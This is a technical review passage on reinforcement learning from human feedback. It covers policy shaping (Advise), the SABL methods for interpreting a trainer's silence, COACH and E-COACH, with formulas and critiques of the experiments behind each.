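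Some evidence suggests that people also expect those being punished to look for a message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates disapproval to work as well as a harmful one. This finding is about people's expectations, not how much anyone learned.

In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that learners have good reason to treat feedback as a message. A girl who shares her toys only to earn her father's praise has no reason to share when he is away, but if she takes the praise as information that sharing is worthwhile, she can keep sharing without it. Teaching is also easier, because the learner has no incentive to repeat a rewarded step in a loop to collect more reward, which the teacher would otherwise have to prevent with punishments.

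In that argument, the message is about an action's value, which is close to how TAMER interprets feedback, while in the 2019 model it is about whether the action was correct. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the recognition that "human feedback is not an MDP reward" (the standard kind of reward in reinforcement learning) as the main theoretical contribution of this research. The dog experiments support this view for learners that plan ahead, but they do not show which message people are sending, because a trainer who praises every good step could mean either.

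## Policy shaping: reading feedback as right or wrong labels

If praise means "that move was correct", a program has to use it to estimate how likely the move is to be correct instead of adding up the praise. *Policy Shaping* (2013), by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, introduced an algorithm called Advise that does this. The agent also learns from a reward programmed into the task, such as the points in a game, and the trainer's labels speed up that learning.

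### From labels to probabilities

Policy shaping describes the trainer with two numbers, C (consistency), the chance that a label is correct, and L (likelihood), the chance that the trainer labels a given action at all. Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer knows the best action, and that errors arise between what the trainer means and what the agent receives. The agent needs an estimate of C but not of L because, as in TAMER, an unlabelled action changes nothing.

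For each action in each state, the program keeps a difference D, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is correct is then

C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

If C is 0.8 and D is 2, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. A third "right" raises it to 0.98. Twelve "right" labels and ten "wrong" ones also give 0.94, because each "wrong" cancels one "right". If C is 0.55, barely better than a coin toss, a D of 2 gives only 0.60.

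This formula judges each action alone, so several actions in a state can be correct. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed that the trainer has just one best action in mind. A "wrong" for one action is then evidence for the others, and the weight for action a becomes

C^(D for a) × (1 − C)^(sum of D for all other actions)

The program rescales these weights to add up to 1. Suppose the corridor robot has two "right" labels for stepping right from the middle square and one "wrong" label for stepping left. The weights are 0.8² × 0.2⁻¹ = 3.2 for stepping right and 0.8⁻¹ × 0.2² = 0.05 for stepping left. The probability of stepping right is therefore 0.98, the same as if the trainer had given a third "right" label for stepping right instead of the "wrong" label for stepping left. Ho and colleagues' action-signalling dogs used the same calculation, except that they treated stronger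 praise as more reliable.

Both formulas treat every label as independent evidence. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) points out that a person who misjudges a move once may well do so again. If a trainer wrongly believes a move is good and praises it five times, the first formula with C at 0.8 gives a probability of 0.999 that the move is good, although the last four labels added little information.

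### Multiplying two policies

The agent learns from the task's own reward by Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a bell curve of possible values for each action instead of a single estimate. The curve narrows with experience. To get the probability that each action is best, the agent draws from these curves many times and counts how often each action has the highest value.

The program now has two sets of probabilities for which action is best. It multiplies them action by action and rescales the results to sum to 1, which is the optimal way to combine two sources that err independently. Suppose experience gives going right a probability of 0.6 and the labels give it 0.94. The products are 0.564 for right and 0.024 for left, so the combined probability of right is 0.96. Now suppose a mistaken label gives left 0.8, but long experience gives right 0.99. The combined probability of right is again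 0.96. Labels therefore have the most influence while the program has little experience, and nobody has to decide in advance when that influence should end.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, objected that multiplication gives both sources equal weight even if one is less reliable. The team replied, in the reviews on NeurIPS's *Policy Shaping* page, that the probabilities already express reliability. When C is close to 0.5, the labels barely favour any action, so the product nearly matches the agent's own policy. That answer holds if both sets of probabilities are accurate. But Bayesian Q-learning tends to become confident too soon, and the team had to tune an extra exploration setting by hand to compensate.

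### Converting labels into points

Earlier methods for combining a trainer's feedback with a task's reward turned the feedback into a number on the same scale as the reward. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tried eight ways of adding a finished TAMER model to an agent that was learning Mountain Car from its programmed score. Some made the agent perform worse. For example, when it received the model's prediction as an extra feature of its situation, it scored lower than it did with no trainer. The two best methods by total score were action biasing and control sharing. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, found that the same two methods did best on Mountain Car and on a second task, balancing a pole on a cart.

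Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with these two methods and with reward shaping, the traditional approach. If H(s, a) is the human reward for an action and β is a weight that fades over time, the three work as follows:

- Reward shaping adds βH to the task's reward, and the agent learns from the total.
- Action biasing leaves the learning alone. When the agent chooses, it takes the action with the highest Q + βH.
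- Control sharing takes the action with the highest H with probability β, and otherwise lets the agent choose for itself.

Knox and Stone concluded that human reward should influence the choice of action without changing the learned values. Researchers usually recommend reward shaping to guide exploration, which it does only indirectly, by altering the reward the agent learns from. On the pole-balancing task, reward shaping made no significant difference even at its best setting.

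Advise also influences only the choice of action, but it doesn't require converting labels into points. The designer only has to estimate C, whereas in Griffith and colleagues' versions of the rival methods, the designer has to decide how many points a label is worth, how much each label raises β, and how fast β fades.

### Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher

Griffith and colleagues tested all four methods on tiny versions of two arcade games. Pac-Man had to eat two pellets on a five-by-five grid with one ghost. Frogger had to cross a four-by-four grid with two cars and two water hazards. The agent gained 500 points for winning, lost 500 for dying, and lost 1 for each step. A person had marked the best action in every state, and a program acted as the teacher by sending labels based on these marks, randomly leaving some out or making some wrong.

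The table shows total reward over 300 games, on a scale where 0 is the score of the same learner without a teacher and 1 is the highest possible.

| Case | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal: every action labelled, all labels correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Reduced consistency: every action labelled, 55% of labels correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
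| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0 |
| Reduced frequency: 10% of actions labelled, all labels correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Moderate: half of actions labelled, 80% of labels correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

(The paper's own table prints the settings for the reduced-consistency and reduced-frequency cases the wrong way round. The settings here follow its text and graphs.)

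Advise had its clearest lead with perfect feedback. In the moderate case of Pac-Man, it lost to action biasing and scored slightly below reward shaping. Griffith and colleagues attribute this partly to luck in the settings. Action biasing gave the labels too much influence, but the labels were frequent enough that this pushed Pac-Man towards the goal and did no damage. The reduced-consistency case is better evidence for Advise. Labels that are right 55% of the time contain almost no information, and Advise did about as well with them as it would have with no teacher, while in Pac-Man all three rivals did worse than with no teacher.

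The comparison favoured Advise in several ways. The researchers gave Advise the true value of C in every case, whereas they tuned its rivals for perfect feedback and then kept those settings. The teacher also made exactly the kind of random errors that the formula assumes. Where two actions were equally good, the researchers took 10 points off one so that each state had a single best action.

Griffith and colleagues tested what happens when the estimate of C is wrong. With a true value of 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made the labels almost useless, while an estimate of 1 made learning faster than the correct value did. At 1, however, the program treats any majority of labels as certain, so it can get stuck on a bad action if labels are rare. They therefore recommend a slight overestimate. Since a rough guess seems to be good enough, knowing C exactly probably explains only part of Advise's lead.

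Reward shaping also led to the same kind of loops that had trapped Knox and Stone's frogs. In Frogger, the agent could get stuck in an endless loop when a label was worth more than one point, so the team had to keep the value at one. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost drove it away.

In a larger Frogger game with 33,360 states, Advise still helped, but the three other methods performed about the same as the learner without a teacher. Their weights had decayed before the agent had explored enough of the game. A designer could retune the weights, but would have to do it for each new game.

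Even so, a count of labels helps only if the agent returns to a labelled state, which almost never happens in a task with continuous positions and speeds. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replaced the counts with a neural network that predicts whether an action is correct, and trained it to allow for a known share of wrong labels. They tested it on a simulated robot arm, again with a simulated teacher. After tuning, it scored 14% higher over the course of training than a similar TAMER-based method when 75% of labels were correct, but the two did not differ significantly when 100% or 60% were correct.

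### Whether a count is a value

The NeurIPS reviewer who questioned the multiplication also made the more basic objection that counting labels seems to convert feedback into values, which Griffith and colleagues say Advise does not do. They replied that Advise uses D only to estimate how likely an action is to be right, and never mixes it with the values the agent learns from reward.

Under the one-best-action formula, each action's weight is proportional to (C / (1 − C))^D, where C is the trainer's accuracy and D is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. This ranks actions by their total feedback, as would a learner that scored "right" as +1 and "wrong" as −1 and ignored the future. The total applies only to the state where the trainer gave the labels and doesn't spread back to earlier states as reward does, so the agent gains nothing by repeating a loop of praised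 moves. Action biasing also keeps feedback out of the learned values, so it differs from Advise mainly in how it sets the strength of a label. Advise derives the strength from the trainer's accuracy, which someone could measure, while action biasing needs a number for how much reward each label is worth.

Another reviewer asked about animal trainers who teach a rat to pull a chain by rewarding it first for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Under Advise, this feedback would count as inconsistent. The team answered that the early labels would still lead the rat to the right place, and that the task's own reward would teach it the rest. That answer depends on the task having a reward. An agent that learned only from labels would keep favouring the approach until enough "wrong" labels cancelled the earlier "right" ones.

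### Labels from people

Cederborg and colleagues repeated the Pac-Man test with 26 human teachers. Each watched recorded games and pressed one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". Pac-Man paused after every move to give them time. The researchers then gave each person's labels to a new Q-learning agent and measured its average score over 1,000 games. They used the formula that allows several correct actions and set C to 0.7.

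| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence would mean "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence would mean "could have done better" | 459 | 410 |

The people taught better than the simulated teacher, which surprised the researchers. The simulated teacher knew only one winning policy and marked every departure from it as bad, including moves that would also have won, while people accepted different ways of winning. The result therefore shows the danger of assuming that each state has only one best action, and is weaker evidence of how people compare with a good simulated teacher. It does show that ordinary people's labels can help an agent learn. However, using recordings removed two of the main difficulties of live training,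 because the teachers had time to respond and the player did not change with their feedback.

*Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2018) tested policy shaping live with 24 people who had no machine learning expertise. They trained a policy-shaping agent by spoken praise and criticism, and another agent by saying "up", "down", "left" or "right". The second agent obeyed at once and kept going in that direction for a while. People found the policy-shaping agent more frustrating and less intelligent, and it took longer to train. Much of this may be due to the kind of message, because "left" picks out one move from four while "that is a bad idea" rules out only one. But Krening and Feigh also report that following advice only with some probability increases frustration, because the agent seems to ignore its trainer. A policy-shaping agent will sometimes seem to ignore its trainer too,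 because it chooses its moves by multiplying probabilities.

### What a missing label means

Cederborg and colleagues' teachers stayed silent after about 30% of moves, even though there was a pause for each one. The researchers tried treating silence as a "good" label and as a "bad" one. Treating it as good led to better learning, even with labels from people who had been told that silence would mean "bad".

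Counting silence as approval may have worked because it trained the agent to copy a decent player, whether or not people generally mean silence as approval. The experimenters had played the recorded games themselves, much better than a random player would. The agent also learned better from made-up labels that called every recorded move good than from labels that called every move bad. If a beginner had made the moves, the same rule could have reinforced mistakes.

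Silence may also mean different things from different trainers. It means "wrong" from a dog trainer who gives treats for success and never punishes, but "right" from one who only scolds. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014) first described an algorithm based on this observation, strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL). Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) give a fuller account in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*.

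In their experiments, a virtual dog stood in the middle of the screen while rats approached from 12 points around the edge. The trainer had to teach the dog to run towards the side each rat came from. In 125 of 227 training sessions with volunteers, the trainer responded to most correct moves but not to most wrong ones. In 93 sessions the trainer usually responded to both, and in only six the trainer mainly punished. Many of these volunteers came from dog-training groups. Paid online workers who trained the same dog often responded to both kinds of move in 151 of 178 sessions and mainly rewarded in only 25. The balance depends on who is training, so a fixed rule for interpreting silence would be wrong for some trainers.

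### Learning a trainer's habits

SABL describes the trainer by three numbers. The error rate, ε, is the chance that the trainer misjudges an action. The other two, μ₊ and μ₋, are the chances that the trainer says nothing after judging an action correct or incorrect. The probability of silence is then

- (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ if the action was correct
- εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ if it was incorrect

For a trainer who mainly rewards, with ε at 0.05, μ₊ at 0.1 and μ₋ at 0.9, silence has a probability of 0.14 after a correct action and 0.86 after an incorrect one. Each silence is therefore evidence, by about six to one, that the action was wrong. Swapping μ₊ and μ₋ makes silence equally strong evidence that the action was right. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence is not evidence either way, and SABL learns from explicit feedback by the same rule as Advise, with C equal to 1 − ε.

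The basic version needs someone to supply the trainer's habits in advance. An extended version, I-SABL, infers them. Where explicit feedback has already made the correct action fairly clear, the program can see whether silences tended to follow correct or incorrect moves. It uses this to interpret silences elsewhere, revises its view of which actions are correct, and repeats the process until the policy stops changing. For each situation, it picks the action with the highest value of

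w₁ × (rewards − punishments) + w₂ × silences

The weight w₂ is positive if this trainer's silences seem to mean approval and negative if they seem to mean disapproval.

Loftin and colleagues first compared SABL, with μ₊ and μ₋ set equal, with two learners that averaged feedback as a numeric reward. One ignored silence, like TAMER, and the other counted it as zero, like Cobot. SABL learned the complete task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the other two. This version of SABL also ignored silence, so its advantage must have come from other differences, such as counting labels instead of averaging them, or using only a trainer's last response to each move, which let trainers correct mistakes.

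The second study is the better test of whether interpreting silence as feedback helps. I-SABL learned the complete task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the version of SABL that ignored silence. But only 26 people completed at least one session, and a large share of them were dog trainers who mainly gave rewards, the group I-SABL should help most.

Simulated trainers show how much can go wrong with a fixed interpretation. In a grid world where the agent had to identify one of 192 possible policies, it faced a trainer who mainly rewarded:

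| How the agent interpreted silence | Average steps to identify the policy |
|---|---|
| As this trainer meant it | 65 |
| By inferring the trainer's habits (I-SABL) | 69 |
| Not at all | 153 |
| As approval | Failed in most runs |

I-SABL performed almost as well when it had to infer the trainer's habits as when it knew them. With a trainer who mainly punished, it needed only about 15 explicit signals, because it treated the trainer's increasingly frequent silence as a sign that it was doing well. However, these trainers were simulated using the model's own equations, which real trainers may not follow.

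Real trainers made few mistakes in the rat game. Loftin and colleagues estimate that about 8.5% of the volunteers' explicit responses were wrong, and about 3.4% in one of the online studies. These estimates correspond to a C above 0.9, higher than the 0.7 or 0.8 that the two teams assumed, although the right answer in this game was obvious.

SABL cannot represent a trainer whose strategy changes during a session. In the first volunteer study, trainers kept to one strategy in about 85% of sessions, but in 7% they shifted from mainly rewarding correct moves to responding to both correct and wrong ones. One participant ignored mistakes throughout and rewarded every success at first, but only occasional successes later. Early in that session, silence meant the dog had made a mistake, but by the end it meant very little. Like Advise, SABL assumes that feedback depends on the action and not on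 how well the agent has been doing. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues later rejected this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017).

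## COACH: feedback that depends on how the agent is already doing

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge an action regardless of how the agent has been behaving. They showed people the same step by a virtual dog and varied only how the dog had behaved before it.

### One step, three histories

The dog moved around a small grid of tiles. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, had to train it to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The researchers told them that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour, going left, then up, then on to the goal. A good dog took the shortest path that avoided the green tiles.

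Each person watched the dog make three trips from the same starting tile and responded to every move on a slider like the one in Ho and colleagues' experiments, here coded from −50 to 50. The slider started in the middle each time, so people could give a neutral response without moving it.

The dog ignored this feedback because the researchers had fixed its moves in advance. On the first two trips, one group saw it perform badly, another saw it do alright and the third saw it do well. On the last trip, all three groups saw it do alright. The first step of that trip was therefore the same for everyone, but it was an improvement for the group that had seen a bad dog, normal for the group that had seen an alright one and a decline for the group that had seen a good one. If people judge only the action, all three groups should respond alike.

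| Dog's first two trips | Mean response to the same step | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The groups differed overall (p < 0.01). In pairwise tests corrected for multiple comparisons, the bad-dog group differed from each of the others (p < 0.01), but the alright and good groups did not differ. MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback policy-dependent, meaning that its sign or size for the same action changes with how well the agent has been behaving.

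The evidence that the groups differed is stronger than the evidence that people praised the bad dog. Responses in the bad-dog group were above zero by a one-sided test (p < 0.05), but would not have been significant at the usual threshold in a two-sided test. The gap between that group's mean and median also suggests that most people rewarded the step while some punished it heavily.

Only the bad dog received different feedback, probably because the detour was a mistake for the other two. Both had a shorter route available, so someone who wanted the fastest safe path had reason to scold them for going left. The same step was the first sign that the bad dog would avoid the green.

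More surprisingly, people were, if anything, harsher with the alright dog than with the good one, even though the good one had got worse. This could be chance, or trainers of the alright dog may have been annoyed to see a step they had already responded to twice, while the good dog seemed to have slipped once.

The study was also small. The paper doesn't give the number of participants, but its test statistics suggest about 20 in each group. The study measured only one step in one task, and describing the dogs as "bad", "alright" or "good" may have encouraged people to think about progress. Still, the groups differed in the direction of their feedback, not just its strength, which is hard to explain if people judge only the action.

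### Measuring an action against the agent's usual behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback estimates the advantage, A = Q − V. Suppose, as in a similar example from an earlier version of their paper, that an agent has three actions in some state, with Q values of 0, 5 and 10. Its behaviour everywhere else stays fixed, so these values do not change. V is the average of the three values, weighted by how often the agent takes each action.

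| What the agent usually does here | V | Feedback for the worst action | Feedback for the middle action | Feedback for the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the worst action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Takes the middle action | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Takes the best action four times in five, otherwise the worst | 8 | −8 | −3 | +2 |
| Takes the best action | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The middle action earns +5 from the trainer of a poor agent and −5 from the trainer of an excellent one, although its value is 5 in both cases. A trainer can therefore reward a step towards the right behaviour and punish the same step once the agent can do better. Animal trainers teach a rat to pull a chain this way, and a reviewer had raised that example as an objection to Advise. MacGlashan and colleagues call the strategy "policy shaping", but it is unrelated to the algorithm of that name.

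The last column shows praise for the best action falling from 10 to 0 as the agent adopts it. The trainer can therefore give less and less feedback and doesn't need to announce that training has ended. The first row shows feedback in proportion to the improvement, so the agent can learn which change matters most. Behaviour analysts, who study and teach the use of reinforcement, recommend all three practices.

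The advantage fits the dog experiment only partly. If the bad, alright and good dogs correspond to the worst, middle and best rows, their trainers should have given positive, zero and negative feedback for the detour. People did reward the bad dog and punish the good one, but they also punished the alright dog for doing what it always did. The experiment is therefore better evidence that feedback depends on the agent's policy than that feedback follows the advantage formula.

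Praise for well-trained agents doesn't quite match the advantage either. Once a policy is optimal, no action has a positive advantage, so a trainer whose feedback followed the advantage would never praise a perfectly trained dog. Ho and colleagues' trainers gave less praise as the dog improved, but they did not stop.

### Satisfied trainers and tired ones

Praise may also fall simply because trainers get tired. Cobot's users and the Tetris trainers gave less feedback as time went on, and MacGlashan and colleagues accept that fatigue could explain such declines as well as policy dependence could. Their own experiment largely avoids this problem because every trainer had watched two short trips before the step in question, and because fatigue makes people give less feedback but doesn't turn their praise into scolding.

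In Ho and colleagues' experiment with a single improving dog, the session lasted at most 48 moves, so people had little time to tire before their rewards shrank. Boredom is harder to rule out, because the dog did the same thing perfectly in the days just before the final one.

A good way to test whether feedback depends on the policy would be to make a competent agent get worse. If it does, trainers should start giving feedback again, whereas trainers who had stopped because they were tired would have no particular reason to. Knox and colleagues came close to this test with Tetris agents that misbehaved, but the results were unclear. Trainers' interest also matters, since they gave more feedback when Li and colleagues showed them charts.

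In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined live ratings that 50 people had given agents in three games. Clips that looked alike often received very different scores, though this was less clear in a bowling game than in the two games that required searching. They think people's expectations rise, so wandering around earns praise early on and disapproval later. Their plots show each clip's score but not when the person gave it, so careless rating would produce similar plots.

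Surveys have nonetheless taken up the idea. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists "model dependency" among the properties of feedback, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* concludes that such feedback is better represented as an advantage than as a reward. The second survey bases this conclusion on MacGlashan and colleagues' work, so it adds confidence in the idea but no new evidence.

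### A person in place of the critic

If feedback estimates the advantage, an existing family of learning algorithms can use it almost unchanged. Actor-critic methods have two parts. The actor is the policy, with adjustable numbers θ that set the probability π(s, a) of each action. The critic estimates V, the value of each state, and after every move it computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward and s′ is the new state. This quantity, the temporal-difference error, measures how much better or worse the move went than expected. When the coin-tossing robot in the corridor steps right from the middle square, the reward is 0, the discounted value of the next square is 6.62 and the value of the middle square is 5.24. The error is 1.38, which is the advantage of stepping right. In general the two are equal on average if the critic's estimates are accurate.

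A trainer whose feedback also estimates the advantage can therefore replace the critic. COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, makes this substitution. After feedback f for action a in state s, it changes the policy by

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction to move θ to make action a more likely in state s. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, and negative feedback moves it the opposite way. The learning rate α scales the change. The agent tries some actions more often than others, so those actions would otherwise get more of the updates, and dividing by π(s, a) compensates for this.

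Suppose the robot has one preference number for each direction, left and right, both starting at zero. The softmax rule turns these into probabilities by making each action's probability proportional to e raised to its preference. With α at 0.4, a plus for stepping right raises the preference for right to 0.2 and lowers the preference for left to −0.2. The probability of stepping right rises from 0.50 to 0.60, and a second plus raises it to 0.67. If the trainer gives no feedback, f = 0 and the preferences stay the same.

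MacGlashan and colleagues build on a 1999 result about policy gradients by Sutton and others. It implies that COACH reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, if the average feedback for each action is

Q(s, a) − v(s)

where v(s) can be any amount that does not depend on the action. Setting v(s) to 0 gives a trainer who reports Q, and setting it to V(s) gives one who reports the advantage. The choice of v(s) makes no difference on average because the probabilities in a state always add up to 1. Feedback that favours every action equally pushes all of them up at once, and these pushes cancel.

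This gives some protection against positive bias. Being too generous by the same amount for every action in a state adds noise to COACH's updates but does not steer them in the wrong direction, whereas being generous only with certain mistakes does.

The condition is hard for trainers to meet, because both Q and V depend on the agent's policy, which trainers can't see and have to estimate from what the agent does. Ho and colleagues found that people's daily ratings of the improving dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.93 with the setting that controlled how often it moved at random. Their ratings of its improvement since the day before had an average correlation of 0.85 with the real changes. The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the dog kept improving until the final day and any rising series of ratings would correlate well. A rating of overall ability is also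 much coarser than knowing what the dog is likely to do on each tile.

### Delays and fading traces

The basic update assumes that each response arrives at once and concerns a single action. Real-time COACH relaxes both assumptions. It keeps one or more eligibility traces, which are running records of recent actions in which older ones fade. At each time step the program does the following:

1. It chooses an action at random according to the policy's probabilities, and carries it out.
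2. It adds up any feedback that has arrived, to get f.
3. It looks back d steps to allow for the trainer's reaction time, and updates each trace: e ← λe + ∇π / π, where ∇π and π are for the action taken d steps ago.
4. It changes the policy by θ ← θ + α f e, using the trace that goes with the kind of feedback the trainer gave.

The decay rate λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast credit for old actions fades. In the team's robot experiment, each step lasted 33 milliseconds and the feedback delay d was 6 steps, or about 0.2 seconds. With λ at 0.95, an action one second older than the most recent one in the trace gets about a fifth as much credit. With λ at 0.9999, an action a minute older still gets 83% as much. The trainer can therefore use one kind of press to give feedback on the last moment and another to reward a whole sequence.

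TAMER also spreads credit over recent steps, but only within a fixed window of under a second. COACH's long traces can credit a chain of actions that ended well, but they also credit any irrelevant actions along the way.

### Three kinds of simulated trainer

The published version of the paper compares COACH with TAMER and Q-learning on a grid eight squares wide and five high. The agent started in one corner and earned 5 points for reaching the next corner along the same edge. It lost a point for entering any of the six squares directly between them, so it had to go around. The feedback came from three kinds of simulated trainer. The first gave only the task's own points. The second gave 5 for reaching the goal, 1 for any other correct action, −1 for entering a forbidden square and 0 otherwise. The third gave the exact advantage under the learner's current policy.

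| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points of the task | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with λ at 0.9 |
| Correct actions | Did badly, caught in positive circuits | Slightly better than COACH | Learned well |
| Advantage | Mostly poor; 14% of runs still bad after 100 episodes | Very bad at first; 29% of runs never improved | Best of the three |

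Each algorithm did best with the feedback that suited its design. But COACH performed reasonably well with all three types, provided it had a trace for the first. That is useful if designers cannot know in advance how people will reward an agent.

The comparison is weaker evidence about TAMER than it seems. According to the paper's formula, the simulated version adds each signal to a running total, whereas TAMER moves its prediction towards the latest signal. The simulated version also took a random action a fifth of the time, which TAMER normally doesn't do. No person supplied any of the feedback, so the comparison cannot show which kind people give.

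### Five behaviours for a TurtleBot

To try COACH on a harder problem, MacGlashan and colleagues used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds it could drive forward or backward, turn either way, or do nothing. Hand-designed features described where a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top appeared in the image, and roughly how near they were. The trainer could see the robot but not these features, and sent +1, +4 or −1 with a Nintendo Wii controller. The +1 and −1 signals used the trace with λ at 0.95, and the +4 signal used the trace with λ at 0.9999.

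The trainer taught three simple behaviours directly:

- Push–pull: approach the ball when it is far away, and back away when it is near.
- Hide: back away from the ball when it is near, and turn away when it is far.
- Ball following: drive to the ball.

The other two behaviours combined separate lessons. For "alternate", the robot first learned to approach the ball and turn away once it was close, then learned the same with the cylinder. With both objects present, it went back and forth between them. For "cylinder navigation", the trainer used the ball as a lure, as an animal trainer might use food. Once the robot had learned to follow the ball, the trainer led it to the cylinder and gave +4 feedback once. Because the trace was long, this feedback reinforced the whole approach, and afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

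COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes, including the time to check that it worked. TAMER, using the same features, learned the three simple behaviours but not the two combined ones. It failed at "alternate" because it had forgotten some of what it learned about the ball by the time the trainer had taught it about the cylinder. It failed with the lure because its credit window is too short for a reward at the cylinder to credit the turns that led there.

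The researchers then set up a case in which TAMER forgot what it had learned. They used a rapid burst of rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw the ball, and they taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

Suppose TAMER predicts a reward of 4 for staying and 3 for driving forward. The agent stays, and the trainer sends 1. With a step size of 0.5, the prediction for staying drops by half the difference, to 2.5, so driving forward now has the higher prediction. Fainter praise for a learned behaviour can therefore make the agent abandon it, and if feedback depends on the agent's policy, praise should be expected to fade as the agent improves. Under the basic COACH update, by contrast, any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

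This unlearning follows from TAMER's update rule, so it does not depend on who the trainer was. The rest of the robot study is weaker evidence. The trainer was one of the paper's authors, who knew how COACH worked and deliberately scaled feedback to improvement and let praise fade. A trainer who knew TAMER equally well might have kept praise steady and avoided some of the forgetting. The paper also describes which behaviours worked but gives no scores or count of attempts. The study shows that an expert can teach a real robot quickly with COACH, but not that an ordinary person can.

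The robot also ran a variant of the algorithm that changes action preferences directly instead of following the exact gradient in the proof. Poole and Lee noted in 2021 that it was still unclear how COACH compared with other versions of TAMER, including one with an actor and a critic. By then *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) had extended COACH to deep neural networks.

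### The missing discount factor

COACH has "convergent" in its full name, but its convergence proof covers only the basic update under particular conditions. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) object that COACH leaves out the discount factor γ. In the theory behind COACH, γ both shrinks later rewards and gives less weight to states that the agent reaches late in a run. The decay rate λ can do something like the first but not the second, so COACH gives an update at step 10 as much weight as one at step 0.

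Shah and colleagues illustrate the problem with a trainer who reports the immediate reward for each move. Going left from the starting state brings 4 points and then 10 more, while going right brings 10 points at once. With a discount factor of γ, going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. They say COACH behaves as if γ were always 1, so it goes left even when the task calls for more short-sighted behaviour.

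Shah and colleagues claim in their abstract that COACH can behave suboptimally under three kinds of feedback: immediate reward, a 1 or 0 for whether the action matches the trainer's target policy, and the advantage. In the body of the paper, they argue this only for the first two, and accept MacGlashan and colleagues' argument that COACH should converge under advantage feedback. They also cite Ho and colleagues' experiments as evidence that people do not typically report immediate reward. The objection is therefore weakest for advantage feedback, which COACH was meant for and where γ is already part of the trainer's judgement.

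Their variant, E-COACH (episodic COACH), starts a fresh trace for each run, lets it grow without fading, and multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the run began:

- e ← e + ∇π / π
- θ ← θ + α γᵗ f e

E-COACH provably converges under all three kinds of feedback. With immediate rewards, each action is credited with all the discounted reward that follows it, which on average equals Q(s, a). This makes E-COACH equivalent on average to REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm that reaches a local optimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is also zero. With advantage feedback, the responses to later actions average to zero because the advantage measures each action against the agent's own average, so only the response to the action itself remains.

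For right-or-wrong feedback, the proof is that the trainer's target policy collects the most reward if each 1 counts as a reward, because it earns 1 + γ + γ² and so on forever. This holds only if correct behaviour keeps earning reward after the agent reaches the goal. If the task ends there, the agent can earn more by repeating a loop with net positive reward, like those Knox and Stone found.

Shah and colleagues tested E-COACH, TAMER and Q-learning on a 10-by-10 grid with three kinds of simulated feedback (right-or-wrong judgments, immediate rewards and the advantage), running each algorithm ten times for 150 episodes. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds. TAMER did badly with immediate rewards and had difficulty with the advantage. Q-learning succeeded here with right-or-wrong feedback, but in MacGlashan and colleagues' simulation similar feedback trapped it in loops. The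 two simulations used different grids and different amounts of reward, and perhaps handled the goal differently. Shah and colleagues did not test the original COACH, so their results don't show whether E-COACH learns better.

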